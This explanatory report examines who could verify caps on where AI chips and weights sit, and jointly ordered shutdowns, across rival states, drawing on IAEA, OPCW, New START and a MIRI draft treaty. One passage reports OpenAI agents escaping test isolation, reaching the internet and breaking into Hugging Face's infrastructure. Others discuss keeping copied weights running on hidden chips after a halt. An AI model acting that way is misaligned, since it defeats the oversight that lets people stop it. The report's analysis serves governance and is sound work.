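# Who would verify limits on where AI components run, and joint shutdown of AI systems, across rival jurisdictions

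## What location caps and joint shutdown would ask of the parties

States or companies that don't trust one another to control a powerful AI system alone could commit to a location cap and a joint shutdown. A location cap limits how much of the system may be in one jurisdiction or under one party's control. A joint shutdown gives several parties a shared power to halt the system, under a rule on how many of them must act. Both commitments are easy to write into a treaty but harder to check, because the parties that most need such a treaty are adversarial groups, meaning states, companies or armed factions that expect one another to cheat whenever they would gain from it.

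### Capture, and a system nobody can stop

A location cap is meant to prevent one country from seizing a shared AI system. If ten countries pay for a system and all its computers are in one of them, that country's government can send police to the data centre, leaving the other nine with shares in something they cannot reach. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes such a case, in which the United States takes full control of the data centres once the system exists. The research note considers how several governments might jointly build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. If the partners spread the computers across several countries, a government that seizes one site gets only some of them.

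Joint shutdown addresses the fear of an AI system that nobody can stop. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act over many steps with little supervision) found a way to communicate during a test in which they were supposedly isolated from one another. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. The legal scholar Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Halting one copy of such a system may achieve little. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), when an AI deployment runs across several data centres and countries, stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on that instance or somebody can interrupt them too.

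Perez also had two language models classify recorded incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 of them for analysis. In 632 of these, a stop was possible but absent. In 506 of the 632, the gap was legal, because the means to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to require its use. For autonomous systems, however, 30 of 35 gaps were technical. Most of those 30 cases involved vehicles and robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about a large model spread over several data centres. A joint shutdown would still need both a rule on who may order the halt and a mechanism to carry out the order.

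An AI system that runs entirely in one country is easy to capture, and easy for that country's government to switch off. If a location cap spreads the system over three countries, no single government can seize all of it or halt all of it. Joint shutdown is partly a way to restore the ability to halt the whole system, which the cap takes away.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an early research agenda on AI risks to human survival, considers two rules for shutting down a system with several overseers. If every overseer must consent, one holdout can keep a dangerous system running. If any overseer can order a shutdown alone, one party can threaten everyone who has come to depend on the system, and overseers who halt it too often make it not worth sharing. A quorum rule, also called a k-of-n rule, lies between the two and lets an action take effect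 once any k of the n parties approve it.

### Where the two ideas come from, and what governments have signed

The two commitments come mostly from separate lines of proposals. Joint shutdown comes from work on shared control, which includes the 2020 agenda and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The 2024 paper sketches a shared "start switch", in which chips begin a large job only after all the parties have signed it cryptographically. It calls the idea speculative and warns that it could give enormous power to everyone with a veto. Location caps come from work on tracking hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, lists a registry in which owners record with a central regulator which AI chips they have and where those chips are. Any location cap would need something like this registry, in addition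 to the limits themselves.

The Forethought note combines location caps and joint shutdown in one design. It would put half of a joint project's computing capacity in the United States and half in the other founding members, and give the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches. It would also encrypt the model and divide it among the founders, so that unlocking it would require two thirds of them, or six of the nine countries named. But the founders are the United States and eight of its allies, with China free to join later on lesser terms, and the note leaves open how rivals would police either commitment. The draft treaty text at the end includes the half-and-half split but has no clause on the kill switches, and it names nobody to check either. The note's author expects the specifics to be wrong.

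No agreement in force appears to commit its parties to either location caps or joint shutdown. The evidence on shutdown is fairly good, because Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international texts, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and all seven are national or regional laws: the European Union's AI Act, one Californian statute, one Vietnamese, and two each from China and Korea. Only the European law, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws apply to an AI system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the G7 code of conduct and the OECD's AI principles do not bind anyone to stop a system, and the voluntary accord that executives of six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not mention doing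 so. Perhaps the nearest thing to a shared power is the European Commission's right to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model throughout the Union, but the Commission is one institution acting under one body of law, not a group of rival governments sharing control.

There is less evidence on location caps, since nobody seems to have made a comparable survey. Data-residency laws require companies to keep certain data inside a country, which is closer to the opposite of a cap. The newest multinational text, the San Francisco Declaration that the United States and nine partners signed on 15 November 2026, concerns theft, smuggling and supply-chain security, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The same report describes talks between Washington and Beijing on sharing ways to test AI systems and an emergency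 mechanism, not yet operating, for notifying each other of serious AI incidents.

### An invented agreement between A, B and C

There is no real treaty to examine, so this section uses an invented one to show what the parties would need to prove. Jurisdictions A, B and C run one AI system together. Each makes a declaration, which is a formal statement of what it holds and where. A declares 120,000 chips, and B and C declare 90,000 each, for a total of 300,000. No party may hold more than 40 per cent of the total, which is 120,000 chips, so A is exactly at its limit. Any two of the three may order a halt.

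Real holdings are far less even. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. If those three signed the agreement, the largest system they could run under a 40 per cent cap would use 25 per cent of the world's capacity, made up of 10 points from the United States, 10 from China and all 5 from the European Union. Some 65 American points would legally remain outside the agreement and could run a copy of the system if anyone moved the model there. The cap protects the parties only as far as they also control where the model goes, which is much harder than controlling where chips go.

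### Chips can be counted, weights can be copied

A component is any part the system needs to run. The components are chips, model weights, serving software, cryptographic keys and a power supply.

Chips are well suited to verification for several reasons given in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists who advise the United Nations. Advanced AI needs very large numbers of chips, which fill big, power-hungry buildings that outsiders can detect. The chips' capacity can be measured, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. A cap on each jurisdiction's share also depends on the fact that a chip can be in only one jurisdiction at a time.

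Weights have none of these properties. They are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does, and they are stored as files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds them in B cannot tell whether C also has them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that preventing determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help, and in the A-B-C agreement the governments themselves are the likely thieves. "40 per cent of the weights" is therefore a meaningful limit only if the parties divide the model so that none of them ever has a complete working copy, as Forethought proposes.

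Serving software, the programs that load the weights onto chips and handle users' requests, is also easy to copy, and much of it is free to download. Cryptographic keys are short strings of digits that unlock encrypted weights or authorise a command such as a halt. They are the smallest component and possibly the most important one for joint shutdown, and someone can steal a copy while leaving the original in place. The power supply, by contrast, runs through substations, which are large and stay where they are, and a meter can record the power that passes through them. But the UN brief notes that tamper-detecting power meters cannot show what the chips drawing that power are computing.

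An AI system may also be located in several places at once, with or without a treaty. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that developers have already trained several leading models by combining the computing power of more than one data centre.

### Where a chip stands, whose law governs it, who runs it

When people say that an AI system is "in" a country, they may be referring to the physical location of its chips, its legal jurisdiction, or its operator. Legal jurisdiction means the state or states whose law governs the chips or the people who use them, and the operator is whoever decides what the chips run. All three coincide for a server in a company's own basement, but they often do not for large AI systems.

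If A has enough power over the company that runs the joint system, A can halt everything alone, regardless of the quorum rule or how evenly the chips are divided. The best recent example of such power began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models. The order covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff as well as users abroad, regardless of where the chips were located. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide, and full service returned only on 1 July.

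A chip can be in one country, serve a company from a second, and fall under the export law of a third. On the day of the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department released a rule that aims to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The UN brief treats renting as a general weakness, because a developer can defeat any check based on location alone by renting capacity elsewhere.

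Under the invented agreement, whether A complies can depend on whether chips are counted by location or by operator, even if nobody lies or hides anything. Suppose a company from A rents 30,000 of the chips in B. Counted by location, A still has 120,000 of the 300,000 chips, or 40 per cent, and complies. Counted by operator, it has 150,000, or 50 per cent, and does not. The parties therefore have to specify which count they mean. If they mean both, as the definition of a location cap allows, the verifier needs leases and usage records as well as a count of chips. B's help is essential because the chips are subject to B's law. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI systems already in use, concludes that such rules in general bind across a border only if the jurisdiction on the other side cooperates.

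### Verification, and the chips that nobody declared

Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping an agreement. Enforcement is what the parties do about a breach, such as imposing sanctions, cutting off supplies or compelling a correction. An audit is one method of verification, in which an examiner with some access inspects records, sites or software and reports the result. The UN brief lists audits by people alongside software mechanisms, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protection.

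Some designs combine verification and enforcement. A chip that will not start without every party's signature, for example, leaves little to punish afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to power off certain chips if the treaty's verification body judged that it could not get enough assurance about what those chips were doing. Inspectors or approved devices would then have to keep confirming that the chips were off. A party that blocked the inspectors would therefore lose the use of its chips without anybody having to prove a violation.

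Every check requires the inspected party to give up some secrecy, and the UN brief warns that even basic facts such as location and computing capacity can reveal other strategic information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that a declaration of who owns which data centres is less directly useful to a competitor than a declaration of what the chips compute, which would contain a developer's weights and algorithms. Checking a cap by location reveals comparatively little, because B and C need only the first kind of information about A.

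A declaration must be correct, meaning that what it lists is as stated, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the declared sites and counting the chips. To test completeness, they must rule out chips everywhere else, which is a far larger job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides AI verification in much the same way, into checking for undeclared clusters of chips and checking for undeclared uses of the declared ones.

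The A-B-C agreement shows how much depends on complete declarations. A declares 120,000 of 300,000 chips, exactly the 40 per cent cap. If A also keeps 60,000 chips in an undeclared hall, they add to both its holding and the total, so its true share is 180,000 of 360,000, or 50 per cent. A then has as many chips as B and C together, even though every line of its declaration is correct and every count at its declared sites matches. A party below the cap can hide some chips without breaching it. If A and C hid nothing, B, which declares 90,000, could hide 50,000 and hold 140,000 of 350,000, exactly 40 per cent.

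Declaring too many chips can cause the same problem as declaring too few. If B and C each declared 90,000 chips but had only 60,000 in working order, the true total would be 240,000, and the 120,000 that A honestly declared would again be half.

The hidden hall matters most after a halt. B and C order the halt, all 300,000 declared chips shut down, and inspectors confirm it, but A still has 60,000 running in the hall. If A copied the weights there beforehand, its share of the working system has risen from 50 per cent to 100. Halting only the declared chips benefits whoever hid some, so a party that suspects a rival of hiding chips will hesitate to vote for a shutdown.

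### Five questions for whoever does the checking

| Question | In the A-B-C agreement |
|---|---|
| Where is it? | Do the 120,000 chips that A declares really stand in A? |
| How many are there? | Does a hall listed at 20,000 chips contain 20,000, or 35,000? |
| What is missing? | Does A have a site that it never declared? |
| Is it off? | After B and C order a halt, have all the chips stopped, and do they stay stopped? |
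| Has it moved? | Have chips, weights or keys gone elsewhere since the last check? |

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists even the simplest of these tasks, verifying chip location, as an unsolved technical problem, along with shared governance of a single model.

There are five main views on who should verify compliance. The most familiar proposal is an international inspectorate, a standing body separate from the parties that inspects them and reports what it finds. Others would have the rivals check each other in three ways: party-on-party inspection, in which officials from some parties inspect sites inside another; challenge inspections, held at short notice when a party suspects a violation; and national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. Engineers tend to favour hardware checks, above all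 attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed statement of its identity, its location or the software it runs. A more modest approach leaves verification to each country's own regulators, with independent auditors to check the companies. Sceptics think that a determined state can hide what matters from all of these, and that nobody should stake their security on an agreement whose breach they might never detect.

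## The case for an international inspectorate

Governments already run international inspectorates for nuclear material, chemical weapons and nuclear tests, and people who want one for AI usually start from those. If three parties inspect one another, each sends teams to the other two, so they have six sets of visits to negotiate. Ten parties would have 90, and the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would have 37,056. With an inspectorate, each party deals with a single body. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 analysis of arms control treaties from Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari give this as a reason to build a new inspectorate for AI. They found that treaties with many members use institutional inspectors far more often than treaties between two.

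The main reason for A, B and C to use an inspectorate is that its findings would be, as the Uppsala team puts it, harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Three parties could probably manage the six sets of visits needed to inspect one another. But suppose B's officials report that A has more chips than it declared. If A then has to give some up, B's share of the joint system rises. A can point to that motive and dismiss the report, and C has no easy way to tell who is right. An inspectorate's staff gain nothing from a change in A's share, although A could still question their impartiality because of their nationalities or the body's funders.

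A standing body also accumulates skill and equipment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties themselves, presumably because an organisation that expects to last twenty years can justify paying for cameras and data links. Keeping skilled staff is harder. Inspectors at the atomic energy and chemical weapons bodies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons body also limits service to seven years, so it regularly loses staff it has trained.

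The pay gap matters most if inspectors have to judge whether an AI model is dangerous. It matters less for verifying a location cap, because a competent technician can count the chips in a building.

### How the three existing bodies work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each nuclear facility first measures its material and declares the type, quantity, form and location of each item, according to Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026). Analysts then work out what the facility should contain, given what has come in and gone out, and compare that with what inspectors find.

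The same bookkeeping would work for chips. If B starts the year with 90,000, receives 10,000 and destroys 4,000 under supervision, inspectors should find 96,000. If they count 93,000, B has to explain where the other 3,000 went. The method suits chips better than uranium, because chips come in whole units with serial numbers, while some nuclear material is a powder or a gas that operators can measure only approximately. Krawec still considers such hardware lists a distant prospect, because nobody yet has the power to demand them.

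The IAEA relies between visits on cameras and seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved equipment. It has more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals in place, according to an agency statement quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put its workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. The draft agreement gives a lower figure of just over 700 declared facilities, probably because it leaves out places that hold only small amounts of material.

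For its first decades the agency mainly checked whether states' declarations were correct. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a weapons programme that Iraq had never declared, and the agency's members turned their attention to whether declarations were complete. In 1997 its board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state reports on more of its nuclear industry and admits inspectors to look for undeclared material. By June 2025, 144 states had accepted it.

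Krawec attributes much of the agency's success to comparing three sources of information: the state's own reports, data collected by the agency's inspectors and instruments, and outside information such as trade data, news and tips from other governments. A state that cheats has to keep all three consistent. The agency reaches a conclusion about each country about once a year, which would be adequate for a location cap. But after a halt, B and C would need one about A within hours.

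The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has more experience with private industry. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, companies that make or use listed chemicals above set quantities declare them to their own government. The government passes the declarations to the OPCW, whose inspectors visit plants to check them. About 100 international officials do this work, according to the Uppsala team. Since most data centres are also private, an AI inspectorate would need similar arrangements, including national laws like the one the US Congress passed in 1998 to apply the convention to American companies.

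Any member of the convention may also request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the suspected state cannot veto it. The organisation's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. This is about as strong a formal right as an inspectorate could have, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that members do not use it when the suspected violator is backed by a great power.

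The nuclear test ban organisation (CTBTO) relies on a network of 337 facilities, including seismometers, underwater microphones, and stations that sample the air for radioactive particles. It collects the data at a centre in Vienna and passes them to all members. Each government then decides for itself whether a country has tested a bomb, so none has to trust the organisation's summary. A, B and C might find this easier to accept than an inspectorate that delivers verdicts.

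All three bodies took a long time to build. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the IAEA had no model agreement on inspections until 13 years after its founding, and the Additional Protocol came 27 years after that. Governments negotiated the chemical weapons treaty for more than a decade before opening it for signature in 1993, and it took effect four years later. The test ban treaty dates from 1996 but has never entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it, so its members still cannot request the on-site inspections it provides for.

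Critics can reasonably object that AI moves too fast for an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. On the IAEA's timetable, between six and 26 cycles would pass before inspectors had a standard agreement to work under. Supporters have two good replies. First, a new inspectorate can start small, as the IAEA did when its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Second, a rule about numbers of chips goes out of date more slowly than a rule about what models may do. Inspectors would have to update their table of how much each new chip counts for, but they could keep the same counting method.

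### The agreement drafted at MIRI

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone. Their draft aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence and does not deal with sharing control of a system. But to enforce a ban, its parties would have to know where the world's AI chips are, and the arrangements for locating them would also work for a location cap with almost no changes.

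The draft measures chips against the H100, a widely used AI chip made by NVIDIA. Any set of chips that is in one place or joined by fast connections, and has more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, must be in a facility that its government has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit affects almost no private individuals.

MIRI's researchers chose the limit of 16 H100s with training in mind. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring above 10²². On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days and the prohibition threshold in two years. Somebody with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore train a small model, but would need more than two years to train a prohibited one.

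A location cap could work with a much looser limit. To raise its true share from 40 to 41 per cent, A would have to hide about 5,100 chips, which would fill more than 300 sites of 16. A joint shutdown needs a tighter limit, because a party that has copied the weights needs only enough chips to run them. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which can hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte per weight, though not at two. Developers often compress models to one byte per weight. A site small enough to escape all monitoring could therefore keep a copy of the shared system running slowly after a halt.

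The MIRI draft gives each government 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register. The register lists the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers and how they are connected, and the government updates it at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a bigger building, but they still own the chips and can use them remotely. Each site must be easy for inspectors to reach, for example within 12 hours of an international airport. If there are too many sites to watch, a party can be required to merge some of them.

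Several rules keep the register accurate afterwards. Anyone moving chips needs approval and must give 14 days' notice so that inspectors can watch. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, which prevents a party from writing off 10,000 chips and quietly repairing them. Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, which could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. An international body has an advantage over rival governments here. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States, and MIRI's researchers suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

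An appendix to the draft sets a slower timetable than the treaty text. Inspectors would be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest would take two years. This is more believable than 120 days for everything, but the first day's work would still require months of preparation, and the draft assumes that governments will have started tracking chips before the treaty takes effect. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual path to that point, in which the United States and China first track their own hardware, then exchange information about it, then test inspection methods together.

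### Who sends the inspectors, and who can stop them

A coalition technical body would oversee both the declared facilities and the limit on unmonitored ones. It would keep the registers, approve transfers, set inspection standards, and lower the limit below 16 if necessary. Its director-general could make urgent changes alone, lasting up to thirty days. The parties' own staff would do most of the monitoring and the technical body would coordinate them, so it would not quite be an inspectorate.

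An Executive Council would sit above the technical body. It would at first consist of the United States and China and could act only when both agreed, so either could block a challenge inspection of its own sites. Once the council approved an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to let the team in, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each party would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. MIRI's researchers modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's council votes to stop it.

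The most serious objection to inspectorates in general is that they can do only what their members permit. MIRI's researchers accept this limitation because they think no agreement is workable without both the United States and China, and that each will insist on checking the other through its own analysis. They therefore require the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments. Other members have no such right. If A and B ran the joint system on these terms, C would have to rely on the word of two rivals, which it wanted an inspectorate to help it avoid.

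A different version of the treaty, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's founder and its president, would create a stronger body. *Article III* establishes an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, but each has one vote and no veto, so eight votes would be enough to send inspectors into China or the United States over their objections. Under *Article X*, the agency carries out challenge inspections itself. All members would fund it, on a scale based on their UN contributions.

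The second version is clearly better for A, B and C because A cannot block an inspection alone if two of the three can approve it. A could still refuse the inspectors entry, and no inspectorate has troops to force its way in, but the inspectors could report the refusal within a day. B and C would learn something from that report that they could not learn from a deadlocked council, although they would still have to decide how to respond.

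### Two other designs

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency that would both promote and police AI. The IAEA has a similar double mandate for nuclear technology, which gives countries without nuclear weapons a reason to join. His agency would grow in five phases. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would run their first evaluations and then pool their methods. Governments would then agree common standards at international summits. The agency would next begin to monitor compliance, partly by remote means, and would try out inspections of data centres only in the last phase.

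Those inspections would be light. Belfield expects chips to have built-in monitoring features by then, so inspectors would check randomly chosen racks for tampering. If A had tampered with one rack in twenty, checking 60 at random would give inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one tampered rack.

Members would also risk losing access to advanced chips. Under a companion treaty, states that make these chips would sell them in large quantities only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Because chips go out of date quickly, a country that lost access would soon fall behind. But the threat works only on a country that has to buy its chips from the treaty's members, and China has begun to make its own.

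Belfield also answers critics who think AI is too intangible for IAEA-style inspection. He agrees that a trained model is intangible, but argues that inspectors can monitor the huge amounts of equipment and electricity needed to train one. This is a fair answer about chips, but it doesn't address the copying of weights. The bigger problem for verification between rivals is that he doubts China would join, citing general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese resentment of American export controls, and Western fears of espionage. He concludes that an agency of American allies is more likely, which might be worth having but would not inspect adversaries.

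Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, supported by inspections. Their proposed Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data on electricity grids, semiconductor exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites, and would visit others when a member requested it or the network detected an anomaly. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to accuse another.

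Automatic triggers are the best answer so far to the problem of consent. If A hid 60,000 chips, each drawing 700 watts like an H100, the chips alone would use 42 megawatts. If that load appeared at a site missing from A's register, inspectors would set out without a vote by B or C, and A would have agreed to this rule before it had anything to hide. The team leaves open how sensitive the triggers should be. Factories use that much power too, and countries would soon resent the inspections if inspectors were repeatedly sent to aluminium smelters.

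Unlike the test ban network on which it is partly modelled, the network relies on some data that A could control. The shock from a nuclear explosion crosses borders, so a seismometer in one country can detect a test in another without that country's cooperation. Grid data, by contrast, come from the grid operator, who is subject to A's law and may be A's employee. Export records are better evidence because the seller also keeps them, but they are of little help if A makes the chips itself.

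### How many inspectors A, B and C would need

Existing inspections give a rough estimate of how many inspectors would be needed. This assumes that the 300,000 declared chips are in 20 sites of 15,000 each, with eight sites in A and six each in B and C. The IAEA's 3,000 activities at 1,300 facilities come to about 2.3 visits per facility each year, or 46 for the 20 sites. If each visit takes four people one week, and an inspector can spend 25 weeks a year in the field, eight inspectors could do the work.

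Other inspectorates station people on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes about ten inspectors, assuming each works 1,760 hours a year. In an extreme case, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left it.

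| Method | Inspectors per site | Inspectors for 20 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional visits, at the IAEA's average rate | fewer than one | 8 |
| Two residents, in working hours | 2 | 40 |
| Two residents on duty at all hours | 10 | 200 |
| A guarded perimeter, as at Votkinsk | 30 | 600 |

The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year for each party, or 60 in total. If each takes ten people two weeks, carrying out all 60 would require another 48 inspectors.

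Occasional visits, backed by seals and cameras, might be enough for the location cap. Joint shutdown probably requires resident inspectors at all hours, because someone has to be in the building when the order comes and stay to check that nobody switches the chips back on. Covering 20 buildings would take 248 inspectors, including the challenge teams, which is about two and a half times the OPCW's 100 or so inspectors. Analysts, technicians and managers would add to this total.

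The total depends heavily on the number of sites. If the parties spread the same chips over 200 halls of 1,500 each, round-the-clock coverage would take 2,000 resident inspectors instead of 200. This is a strong practical argument for the MIRI draft's requirement to move chips into fewer buildings.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. At the salaries that existing bodies pay, 248 inspectors would cost $20 million to $32 million a year. At $500,000 each, the low end of what leading AI companies pay senior engineers, they would cost $124 million a year. If the 300,000 chips are H100s at 2025 prices, they cost about $9.4 billion, so even the higher yearly payroll is only a little over 1 per cent of the cost of the chips. But that payroll doesn't cover finding undeclared halls, and the 48 challenge inspectors can only inspect sites that someone else has identified.

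## The case for rivals inspecting each other

If an informer inside A told B about a hidden hall, B might not pass the tip to an international inspectorate, because sharing it with staff from many countries could expose the informer. Under party-on-party inspection, B could send its own officials to any site the treaty opened to them, without explaining why it chose that site. These officials would be picked and trained by B and report directly to it. C could also send its own officials, so it would not have to decide whether to believe B.

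Rivals who inspect each other can also punish obstruction without a vote. If country A delays B's inspectors at the gate, B can delay A's the next day. The best record of mutual inspection comes from New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and both made all 18 in 2011, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Rose Gottemoeller, then the department's acting arms control chief, said that whenever the Russians declared an inspection, the Americans declared one about a day later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

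The United States and Russia made 328 inspections under New START between February 2011 and the end of March 2020, according to figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. That is about 36 a year, the most the treaty allowed. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 evidently did not slow the inspections.

Supporters also expect two parties to reach agreement faster than a larger group would. Washington and Moscow set out their aims for New START in April 2009, signed it a year later and were inspecting each other in 2011, whereas the chemical weapons treaty took more than a decade to negotiate. But New START's negotiators could adapt the inspection rules of an earlier treaty, START, which took the two countries nine years to negotiate, from 1982 to 1991. A, B and C would have no earlier treaty to adapt, so START is probably the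 fairer comparison.

### What treaty negotiators have chosen

When only two states are involved, negotiators nearly always have the parties inspect each other. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues sorted 99 treaty provisions for checking compliance by who does the checking. The provisions date from 1959 to 2015 and come from 31 agreements in a database at Uppsala University. Of the 61 provisions in bilateral agreements, 58 (95 per cent) rely on the parties to check each other. Of the 38 in multilateral agreements, 20 (53 per cent) do so, 10 (26 per cent) give the work to a body that the treaty creates, and 8 (21 per cent) give it to an existing outside body.

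The multilateral figures matter more for A, B and C. Even with three or more parties, negotiators chose the parties' own officials as inspectors slightly over half the time.

Challenge inspections are the main exception. Institutions conduct 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they account for only 21 of the 99 mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters in adversarial situations. It may, but challenge rights are also concentrated in multilateral agreements, which use institutions more often anyway. Thirteen cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

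The team also found that party-on-party inspectors tend to get detailed access to particular items, while institutional inspectors get access to wider areas. Detailed access is suited to counting the chips at a declared site, which tests whether a declaration is correct. B's inspectors would need access to wider areas to test whether the declaration is complete.

These figures record what negotiators agreed to, and a provision that nobody ever used counts as much as one that inspectors used every month, so they cannot show which provisions worked. Washington and Moscow also signed many of the bilateral agreements, so the 95 per cent may partly reflect the habits of two governments. The team produced the analysis at a two-day research sprint in April 2026, attended by about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students, and published it as four charts with a short summary.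 Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same 99 mechanisms at the same event, counted 33 treaties instead of 31. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral oversight between governments and AI laboratories, and prepare an international inspectorate for later. They do not recommend that rival states inspect each other's AI.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), by another team at the sprint, scores how demanding each treaty's verification is from 0 to 100. The three highest scores went to treaties between Washington and Moscow: 59 for START, 57 for New START and 54 for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has many members and no agreed verification system, scored 19. The team chose the weights itself and scored each treaty's design, not its results. It plausibly explains the high scores by saying that the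 two superpowers had equal reason, and equal ability, to demand strict checks from each other. The United States and China are less evenly matched in AI, and the United States would have to open far more sites to inspectors.

### One inspection, with missiles and then with chips

A New START inspection checked data that the United States and Russia had already exchanged. Each gave the other a database listing its missiles, launchers and bombers and where they were based, and then reported changes. If Russia took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, for example, it had five days to tell the United States. In about ten years they sent each other 21,727 notifications, or 66 for every inspection.

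A could declare its chips in the same way, by model, serial number, building and rack. The list would be much longer, since A has 120,000 chips and New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year, A would have to report about 16 replacements a day, while the Americans and Russians together averaged about six notifications a day. Software could easily handle the extra work.

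Inspectors need a way to match what they see to the database. Under START, the host put a permanent number on each missile built for a mobile launcher, as the State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* explains. New START extended the rule to all the long-range missiles and heavy bombers it covered. An inspector who found even one missile with an unlisted number had evidence of a violation, so hiding extra missiles at a declared base was risky.

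Manufacturers already give chips serial numbers, which is better than relying on labels that the host applies. But while an inspector can read a missile's number from the outside, a chip is inside a server, usually under a heat sink. Inspectors can have the server opened, which interrupts its work, or ask its software for the number, which means trusting a computer that A controls. Equipment that both sides trust might solve this.

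New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* gave inspectors four hours after landing at an agreed point of entry to name the site they wanted to see. If they wanted to go straight on to a second site, the host had to get them there within 24 hours of their naming it. Restrictions at the chosen site took effect before the inspection began, so the host could not rearrange what the inspectors had come to count.

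This step works less well for chips. A long-range missile needs special vehicles and is hard to move unnoticed, but a few people with a lorry could empty several racks in an evening. If A had 1,000 excess chips in a hall, they would fit in 125 eight-chip servers. A freeze on movement would keep the count accurate only if somebody from B or C was already watching the exits when the team named the site.

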